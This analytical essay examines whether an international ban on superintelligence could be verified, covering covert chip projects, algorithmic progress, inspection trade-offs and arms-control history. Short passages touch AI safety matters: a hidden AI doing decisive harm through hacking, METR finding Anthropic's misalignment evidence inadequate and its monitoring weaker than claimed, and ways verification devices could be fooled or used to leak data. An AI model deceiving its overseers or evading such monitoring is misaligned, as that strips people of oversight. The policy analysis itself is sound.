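One participant in the debate over Plan A thinks most chips break after about five years of use, which would hurt a covert project that couldn't replace them. There is little evidence either way. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, says past generations of AI chips stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years. But developers retire working chips when better ones come along, and a covert project with no access to better ones would keep the old ones running.

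Even rapid wear would not protect a ban for long. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, a stock of 500,000 H100e would shrink to about 54,000 in ten years. But over that decade the chips would perform about 40 percent of the operations they would have performed without failures, because they would do most of their work in the early years. A 2.5-fold improvement in algorithms would make up for the loss.

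### What happens when the project succeeds

The same participant argues that a government with a secret, smarter AI would still have to turn it into power. If that meant building robots, factories and more chips, other states would see the construction and could bomb it. That would give them a second chance to detect the project in time, unless the AI could do decisive harm without much new industry, for example by hacking.

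The protection is weaker when large data centers already exist. A covert project could develop its methods on hidden chips and then have its government seize the declared chips for the final run. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about four weeks on a million H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, although this includes chips it rents abroad and could not seize.

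A government that planned such a seizure would need enough hidden chips to develop better methods, and then a few weeks before anyone could stop it, rather than ten years of secret training. Other governments would therefore have to judge both how many chips it had hidden and how far its secret research had progressed.

### Fixed limits lose their meaning

Better algorithms also weaken every limit that a treaty expresses in chips or operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this has been happening. They combined results from 38 tests on 179 models into a single capability score, C. They then assumed that C depends on the training computation F and on the quality of the methods, b:

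C = k × ln(F) + b

The number k measures how much a model gains from extra computation alone. The estimate comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same methods for every size within a family. The average k across the three families was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

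The uncertainty is very large, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The first two Llama families imply a four- or fivefold improvement a year. The third implies twentyfold, but Ho and colleagues trust that estimate least. The draft treaty uses an older estimate of threefold.

A ban would slow this progress by removing most of the researchers and the big clusters. The earlier guess was that progress would fall to a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped work. At that rate, the sixfold gain now made in one year would take three. The last column below shows how long sixteen H100e, the largest unregistered cluster allowed under the draft, would need five years into the ban to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves at its start. With no progress, the cluster would have to run for five years.

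| Rate of improvement | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years | Time for 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold every year | 7,800 times | 60 million times | 6 hours |
| Threefold every year | 240 times | 59,000 times | 7 days |
| Sixfold every three years | 20 times | 390 times | 3 months |
| Sixfold every ten years | 2.4 times | 6 times | 2 years |

A ban that slows research to a third of its former rate gains a lot of time, but its hardware limit still loses most of its effect within five years. To keep the limit effective for decades, governments would have to nearly stop the research.

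The upper rows probably exaggerate the danger from tiny clusters. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether methods improve equally fast at every scale, so they assumed that they do. Many advances, like the transformer, help large training runs most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A covert project with 100,000 H100e would then benefit much more from such discoveries than a hobbyist with sixteen.

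Companies and regulators already face this problem. IT之家 reports that Anthropic supported a California law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. This tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either cover more and more hardware or cover a lot from the start. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with a low limit, but a government could hardly keep lowering it to the point of registering ordinary gaming computers.

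A treaty could instead limit a model's performance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Companies would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. Such a limit would stay just as strict if pretraining methods improved. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the limit. Inspectors can also measure the loss only of models they know about, so they would still need to decide how many hidden chips are too many.

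### Many years, many chances to find it

A slow project has to stay hidden for longer. If others have an independent 20 percent chance of finding it each year, its chance of staying hidden for ten years is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. A project that needs only two years has a 64 percent chance.

In the earlier example, deterring a government that saw a 2 percent risk of catastrophe required an 88 percent chance of detection. With a 20 percent chance of finding the project each year, inspectors would reach that level after about nine and a half years, just within the estimated decade. If better algorithms cut the project to five years, inspectors would have only a 67 percent chance of finding it, and the government would cheat.

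But the years are not independent. A site that satellites miss in its first year will probably look no more suspicious in its second. Suppose that half of all covert projects are poorly hidden, with a 38 percent chance of discovery each year, and half are well hidden, with a 2 percent chance. The average chance in the first year is still 20 percent. After ten years, however, 41 percent of the projects remain undetected, instead of the 11 percent expected if the years were independent, and almost all of those are well hidden. For a project that has gone undetected for five years, the chance of discovery in the sixth is only about 5 percent.

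Using fewer people, smaller sites and less communication makes a project harder to find, but also slows it down. Detection can improve with time, as staff leave, officials fall out with their superiors and agencies reexamine old satellite images. Plan A predicts that better lie detectors and monitoring technology will make it possible to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Lie detectors are not yet reliable for screening, so a ban that started now could not count on these improvements.

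### Building a project to learn what a hidden one could do

After ten years of a ban, governments might have little idea what a covert project could have achieved. Some critics of the draft treaty therefore suggest that the supervising body run a project of its own. A closely watched team would get about as many chips as a covert project might have, and its progress would show the authorities how much time they had left. If the team made rapid gains with 10,000 H100e, the authorities could tighten the limits on chips.

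Nuclear weapons offer a precedent. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design an atomic bomb from published information. Within three years they had a credible design. The American government learned, without building the bomb, how little a new nuclear state would need to know.

An AI project could not stop at a design so easily. To find out whether a training method works, the team has to train a model with it, which produces what the ban forbids. An author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises this objection but is undecided about the proposal. If an international authority could safely oversee work toward superintelligence, governments could develop it under supervision and would not need a ban. But the author accepts that knowing nothing about a rival's possible progress becomes more uncomfortable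 as the years pass, and compares the proposal to hiring hackers to test a company's security.

A spy could also steal the forbidden algorithms that the official team would produce and give them to a covert project that had failed to find them. Keeping the team's models small would reduce this danger and the previous one, but the team would then learn little about methods that work only at large scale.

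The results would also be hard to interpret. Success would prove that a covert project could do the same, but failure would prove much less, because a different team might have had a better idea. In a safer version, researchers would start with only the methods of several years ago and a limited number of chips, and the test would measure how long they took to rediscover improvements that are already public. What today's researchers already know would bias the result, but they would not have to invent anything dangerous.

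## Why governments distrust inspectors

Satellites, chip records and informants can raise a suspicion about a site, but somebody usually has to go inside to settle it. Governments often refuse to allow this. A refusal doesn't prove that they are cheating, because they may want to protect legitimate secrets that an inspector would also see.

### A trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this side effect is the main obstacle to arms control. Fear of secret cheating can't alone explain why arms control is rare, because a government could always remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere.

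Their model has an arming state, which could build a new weapon, and a monitoring state, which wants to prevent it. In each round the arming state may make a secret attempt, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state notices it with probability τ, which rises as the arming state lets inspectors see more. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. Let S be the value a deal saves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and let Δ be how much better off the arming state is with the weapon than after being caught. Ignoring a small discount for delay, a deal can deter secret attempts if

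[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ λΔ − k

The left side is the most the arming state can expect to lose, because the deal ends whenever an attempt succeeds or is discovered. The right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose the deal saves 10 units of value, and an attempt uses up 0.5 units and has a 5 percent chance of success. Inspectors must then catch at least 16 percent of failed attempts in each round if the weapon is worth 50 units, and at least 42 percent if it is worth 100.

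A second condition is that the monitoring state must prefer keeping the deal to using what it has learned in an attack or an arms race. More access makes breaking the deal more tempting, so this condition limits how much inspectors may see. If the arming state can safely allow only a 30 percent chance of detection, a deal is possible when the weapon is worth 50 but not when it is worth 100.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. This result is encouraging for a ban on superintelligence, where the gain from cheating may be enormous. But it assumes that a cheater can make only modest progress before the other side can react. That assumption is less plausible if a government could seize its declared data centers and finish a training run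 in four weeks.

### Treaties that avoided inspections

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could monitor each other through spies and newspapers. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers.

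Inspectors could have checked aircraft and armies, as they had in defeated Germany. Britain refused inspections because inspectors would have discovered how far its military stocks had run down, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much from inspections about American defenses in the Philippines.

During the Cold War, satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections. Medium-range missiles on trucks could move at night, so the two superpowers needed inspectors to verify a ban on them. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor checked whether each missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without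 revealing details of the other missiles.

The Soviet government had also changed its mind about the danger, concluding that the military had objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. The trade-off therefore depends partly on leaders' beliefs, which can change. Vaynman argues in a later book that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals willing to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

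Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians quarrel over verification because the trade-off is usually severe. Their cases don't fully separate the two explanations, since a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can claim to fear spies.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 have the same ambiguity. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The United States and Britain had reduced their demand from about twenty visits to seven, according to their joint letter to Khrushchev in the State Department's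 *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

Suppose a country had 70 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which to visit. Three visits would give a 20 percent chance of reaching at least one test, seven a 42 percent chance, and twenty an 82 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits would have guaranteed finding a test. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, describes the choice of three or seven as a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept.

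The Americans tried to make the visits less threatening. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, and to make a special arrangement for tremors near secret bases. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told the Soviet ambassador that more automatic seismic stations would shrink the area inspectors had to search. But Rusk also said he would have to oppose a treaty with only two or three inspections, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador* records.

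In July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but still accepted the automatic stations. The governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside, and underground testing continued.

The two sides also disagreed about how many inspections the United States had offered. The Soviets believed an American negotiator had said two to four, while he insisted that he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present. Rusk also suspected that Moscow had lost interest because it wanted to carry out more tests.

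An AI agreement could shrink in a similar way, to a ban on huge new data centers that satellites can see, with no rules on what happens inside existing ones. The draft treaty also sets a quota of 20 challenge inspections a year. If a country had hundreds of industrial sites with unexplained electricity use, its rival could check only a small share of them each year.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

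Khrushchev's suspicion was plausible. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. It eventually monitored more than 300 sites by video camera. Inspectors drove to the sites to collect the tapes until March 1996, when UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio relay with Iraq's consent.

*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), a Washington Post investigation based on documents and anonymous officials, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. The antennas they hid in the relays picked up Iraqi army communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons. Gellman's sources said that officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control but went ahead because the stakes were high and they thought discovery was unlikely.

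Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, didn't believe the story. The relays stood in the open, and Iraqi technicians took them apart all the time, so he thought they would have found an antenna. If Gellman's sources are right, Iraq repeatedly examined the equipment and missed what was inside.

Iraq had good reason to worry about such leaks, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Most of the visits that Iraq obstructed were to Saddam's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, even after Iraq had suspended its weapons programs. Inspectors needed access to these sites because they were also good hiding places.

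After Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, a UN panel advised UNSCOM to use its own employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UNSCOM's successor at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies.

A neutral body could avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state complied. This would work only if each side believed that the body was impartial and that the other side hadn't infiltrated it. The draft AI treaty rules out this solution, because its supervising body would have to share everything it learned with both the United States and China.

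### Iran since 2025

Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Fighting broke out again on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities a second time. At a UN Security Council meeting in October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports.

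*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that IAEA inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025 when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

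Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but declared a "firm commitment" to resume its obligations once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran's ambassador said that holding his country responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

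Outsiders can infer little from Iran's refusal to let inspectors see what survived the bombing. A government that feared another air strike would refuse, and so would one that was secretly building a bomb. The bombing increased other governments' need for access, because they have lost track of Iran's nuclear material, but it also gave Iran more reason to fear what inspectors might reveal.

EconoTimes reports that Iran also objected to an American reward for information about its nuclear program. A government under suspicion might likewise see Scher's proposed rewards for whistleblowers as an attempt to recruit spies.

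### A power no government has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country facing a challenge inspection protect sensitive sites by removing confidential papers, covering equipment and logging off computers, as long as it finds some other way to show that it is complying. Even with these protections, no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

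Governments may be reluctant to demand inspections because an accuser that finds nothing is embarrassed, may have exposed an informant, and can expect a demand for a visit in return. They can also often get an answer through quiet diplomacy. The right to inspect might still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

Challenge inspections at data centers would be harder to arrange on these terms, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers themselves. A chemical inspector can take a sample from a tank while the computers are off.

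### What an AI inspector could take

The most valuable secret in a data center is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A ban would make the weights of the best models more valuable, because nobody could legally train better ones.

Training methods take up even less space. An inspector who examined the code for a mid-sized training run, as the draft treaty requires, could memorize a new method and take it home. The treaty would then have helped spread the kind of knowledge it is meant to contain.

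Governments also use data centers for military and intelligence work. Daley points out that inspectors checking the size of a training run might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which facilities support national security.

The register of data centers could also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues want other states to be able to disable the chips after a breakout, but the same list would be useful in a war over something else, such as Taiwan.

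Inspectors would find more to steal in the United States than in China, because American companies own more chips and stronger models. The United States is also more open, so China can learn a good deal from permits and news reports without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States tended to favor inspections because the Soviet Union was so closed. It would want AI inspections in China for the same reason, but it would have a stronger reason to resist them at home.

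A broader ban would require less access for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars, so that no one would have had to tell army trucks from civilian ones. The equivalent for AI would be to shut down every large data center, so that inspectors would only have to check that the machines were off. Governments object to this, as they would have objected to a vehicle ban in the 1930s, because they would lose the civilian benefits.

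### Why better monitoring may not be enough

Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse. He considers an agreement much weaker than a ban, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Fear of spying makes each government restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

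AI can speed up this cycle. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a data center's records can also reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A government that hands over records today must consider what a rival's future systems might extract from them. Better training methods also keep weakening any fixed limit, which gives opponents another reason to demand stricter checks.

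Daley supports this with historical parallels but doesn't measure how strong the effect is. The missile treaty of 1987 is a counterexample, because a better-designed sensor reduced the fear of spying and made agreement easier. However, the sensor's task was simpler, because it had to recognize one type of missile, and missile designs change more slowly than AI training methods.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected country should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. He also proposes that experts from both sides test the equipment before governments commit themselves. An international group of seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but the work took two decades.

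### A device that reports only the verdict

Engineers have proposed equipment of this kind for chip-use verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), would install special-purpose devices in data centers and build a separate facility that both sides have examined and trust. Baker and colleagues describe what the devices could measure. The process would work roughly like this:

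1. The host declares which models, code and data its chips have been running. It keeps the files and gives inspectors only a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a file.
2. Sealed devices make their own record. Some copy the data that passes between chips, and others measure electricity use.
3. Inspectors pick random moments from the record, after the host has made its declaration.
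4. A small cluster of trusted computers repeats the declared work for those moments and compares the results with the record. It also checks that all the declared work adds up to the computing power the chips used.
5. The cluster reports whether the work matched the declaration and followed the rules. Everything else stays inside.

Random sampling can be very effective. Suppose the operator of a data center with 100,000 H100e secretly uses 1 percent of its capacity for a forbidden run. Those 1,000 H100e could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four weeks. If inspectors check 300 random samples of the chips' work during that time, the chance that at least one comes from the forbidden run is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent. In a data center ten times as large, the same run would take up 0.1 percent of the capacity, and inspectors would need about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

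This assumes that the trusted cluster detects every violation it samples. But running the same model twice can give slightly different results, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater might hide something in them. A host might also design code and data to fool the comparison.

The arrangement would protect weights far better than it would protect smaller secrets. Suppose somebody rigs a device to hide stolen data in its reports, and the reports can carry only 1,000 bits a day. Sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 22 million years. A 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 days, and the coordinates of a secret military site would fit in a single report.

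### What exists and what is missing

Baker and colleagues compare three technical approaches, any of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Approach | Main advantage | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Shows the most about what the chip is doing, and some versions are already common | Chip designs that rivals can check, and replacements for insecure chips |
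| Taps on the cables between chips | Could be added to existing chips | Suitable taps, and software to confirm that the traffic contains only the declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | Could be added to existing chips | Accurate models of how much power each kind of work uses, tamper-proof enclosures, and tests for faked work |

The taps and sensors would also need trusted clusters, which nobody has built for this purpose. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around all three approaches until there is substantial progress on these problems. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The two groups share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they were fully independent.

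A ban that began now would have to rely mainly on inspectors on site, interviews and whistleblowers, along with simple measures such as slow cables between chips.

### Why both sides must trust the device

The monitoring country has to believe that the host hasn't tampered with the device or fed it false signals, while the host has to believe that the device contains nothing like the antennas in Iraq. Neither will accept a sealed box made by the other. American companies also design most of the best chips, so China might suspect hidden functions in them.

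The two sides could agree on a public design and have a large batch of devices made. Each side would cut open a random sample and compare the circuits with the design, and the rest would go into data centers. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved problem. Iraqi technicians reportedly missed an entire antenna, and a malicious change to a chip can be far smaller.

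A device that reports only a pass or fail also makes a failed check hard to act on. The accused government will call the result a malfunction, and other governments will want evidence before they impose sanctions, but the device was built to keep that evidence secret. The parties would therefore have to agree beforehand on what the host must reveal after a failed check, and the host would consider the risk of having to reveal it when deciding whether to allow the device in.

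### METR's inspectors at Anthropic

A milder version of this problem has come up in company oversight. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

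That month, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But it called Anthropic's own report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Some of the examples METR relied on do not appear in the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

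Access clearly mattered here, since an outsider with only the public evidence would have rated Anthropic's monitoring more highly. METR was also independent enough to publish an unwelcome conclusion. But readers have to trust METR about the withheld examples, as they do about the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's study of research speed.

That may be acceptable when the inspector is a nonprofit with a reputation to protect and the readers are the general public. The United States and China would expect more from each other, and each would want its own people to see the evidence. Anthropic could admit METR at little risk because METR doesn't build competing models or plan for war with the United States. No AI company has yet given such access to inspectors from a rival power.

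## Missed violations and false accusations

Inspectors who get inside a suspicious site can still miss a violation (a false negative) or accuse a government that is keeping the rules (a false positive). A missed violation may let a covert project finish its work, and a false accusation may wreck the agreement or start a war.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. The earlier inequality counted compliance as worth zero. If other governments wrongly punish a compliant one with probability f, compliance costs it fP, and cheating pays when

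(1 − d)sG > (d − f)P

As before, d is the chance that others catch a cheater in time, P is the penalty and sG is the expected prize. If the expected prize equals the penalty, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when no innocent government is punished, but 60 percent is needed when one in five innocent governments is punished.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose inspectors have a list of 100 suspicious sites, and one of them hides a violation. Their check catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. On average it flags 0.9 guilty sites and 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged site is guilty is

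0.9 / (0.9 + 4.95) = 15 percent

The check is fairly accurate and wrongly flags only a small share of innocent sites, but most of its alarms are false because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones.

Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more violations. The table is based on the assumption that the evidence from guilty and innocent sites follows two overlapping bell curves, which match the example in the middle row.

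| When the check raises an alarm | Violations caught | Innocent sites flagged, out of 99 | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On weak signs | 98% | 20 | 5% |
| As in the example | 90% | 5 | 15% |
| Only on strong signs | 73% | 1 | 42% |

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but requiring two checks to agree reduces false accusations while increasing missed violations. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first but relies on unrelated evidence, such as an informant instead of a satellite image. Both checks flag a guilty site 81 percent of the time and any given innocent site 0.25 percent of the time. If one site in 100 is guilty, a site that both checks flag is guilty with a probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 99 × 0.0025), or 77 percent. Inspectors who act only when both checks flag a site miss 19 percent of violations, compared with 10 percent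 when they rely on one check.

The two sources must also be independent. A metal smelter is hot and uses a lot of electricity, so it could look suspicious both in a thermal image and in the power company's records. If half of the innocent sites that fail the first check also fail the second for reasons like this, only 25 percent of the sites that fail both are guilty.

Smaller data centers make the problem worse because they are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to consider (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). With 1,000 suspicious sites instead of 100, a site with one flag has a 2 percent chance of being guilty, and a site with two independent flags has a 24 percent chance.

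How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If acting against an innocent site does harm F and failing to act against a guilty one does harm M, acting makes sense when the chance of guilt exceeds F/(F + M). If visiting an innocent site does a fiftieth of the harm of a missed violation, a 2 percent chance is enough. If bombing an innocent site does half the harm of a missed violation, the chance must be above 33 percent. A single flag in the first example would therefore justify a visit but not an air strike. A government that expected a missed violation to end in human extinction might put M so high that a single flag would justify a strike too.

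### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Britain's draft included some verification, which the United States and the Soviet Union removed. At the time, the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons program, which continued under Russia at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

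Tens of thousands of people worked in dozens of institutes and factories, many of which belonged to Biopreparat, an organization that did some real civilian work as cover. At Vector, its virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was for offensive weapons, although others probably guessed. By the earlier whistleblower formula, if each of those 30 had a 1 percent chance of talking, the chance that at least one of them would was 26 percent. Security officers also told scientists that the United States had its own secret program, but never showed them evidence.

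In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government protested repeatedly, but some outside scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the program when he defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. He revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and supplied more details.

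Even then, the program did not end quickly. The United States and Britain confronted Moscow in private, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, but he denied everything. According to Zilinskas, newspaper readers did not learn Pasechnik's name until 1994. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised access to military sites, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into its military biological institutes.

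### Iraq before 1991

Unlike the biological convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors, and Iraq had belonged to it since 1969. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's main nuclear center, Tuwaitha, twice a year. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) by Thorne, who led one of the later inspections, the facilities they saw occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere on the site, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

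*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 account by two other inspectors, Davis and Kay, estimates that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers took part in the program between 1981 and 1991, at a cost of perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. The agency checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. It could have requested a special inspection but never did, and no treaty member had asked it to or offered any evidence.

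Experts had also been looking for the wrong technology. Iraq relied mainly on calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate the two main types of uranium. The United States had used them for its first bombs and then dropped them as inefficient. American analysts therefore discounted the possibility that Iraq would use them, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Inspectors under an AI ban could make the same mistake if they assumed that every dangerous project would train today's kind of model on a large cluster of AI chips.

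The 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's program, partly by luck. An American plane that had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at a large plant at Tarmiya, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Iraq said the plant made electrical transformers. When the first inspectors arrived in May, they found stripped buildings and a power supply far too big for making transformers. The plant's substation could deliver 175 megawatts, about as much as 135,000 H100 chips and their servers would use.

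During that visit, an engineer fled Iraq and described the calutron project. Satellites spotted trucks carrying large discs, which turned out to be magnets. Iraq kept inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by then it was empty. On 28 June, the inspectors arrived at another camp without notice. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased the convoy and photographed the equipment. Iraq declared its enrichment programs on 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection began.

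The UN Security Council gave inspectors in defeated Iraq sweeping rights that few inspectors have ever had, but they still missed a lot. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. Inspectors then learned that Iraq had begun a crash program in August 1990 to build a bomb from reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency was supposed to be monitoring (Albright, 1997, *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*).

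Historians can't be sure how close Iraq came to a bomb. Davis and Kay thought Tarmiya put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from enough material for one. Albright is more doubtful, because the calutrons had technical problems that could have taken years to fix. Only 8 of the 70 planned for the main building were running when the war began.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. An American presidential commission concluded in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) that "these assessments were all wrong."

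Inspectors were already finding reasons for doubt before the invasion of March 2003. They had carried out more than 750 inspections in three months. On 7 March, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that there was "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear program (United Nations, 2003). American analysts had thought Iraq wanted some aluminum tubes for enriching uranium, but ElBaradei's experts studied the designs and purchase records and found that the tubes were almost certainly for rockets.

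*Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7* (Blix, 2003) covered biological and chemical weapons. Blix's teams had looked for the mobile weapons laboratories that intelligence agencies had described, but had found vehicles for testing food. He did not clear Iraq, which still could not prove what had happened to its old stocks of anthrax and nerve agent. He said that resolving the main questions would take months, but the invasion began 13 days after the briefing.

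The commission traced the error partly to the surprise of 1991. Analysts who had underestimated Iraq once were determined not to do it again, and came to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. They dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. Nearly everything they believed about the mobile laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Frequent reports to the president on the same subject looked like confirmation even when they all came from one source.

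A small calculation shows how much these analysts could have learned from inspections that found nothing. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a weapons program exists, and inspectors would find signs of a real one 80 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the analyst's confidence should drop to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10), or 64 percent. An analyst who believes that Iraq can hide everything will stay at 90 percent however many sites the inspectors visit. A 64 percent chance of a weapons program is still a serious concern, but it justifies more inspections better than it justifies an invasion.

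The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though it had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence. Britain's inquiry did examine this, and *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (Chilcot, 2016) concluded that the British government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified" and that nobody had properly challenged the intelligence. By July 2009, the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis.

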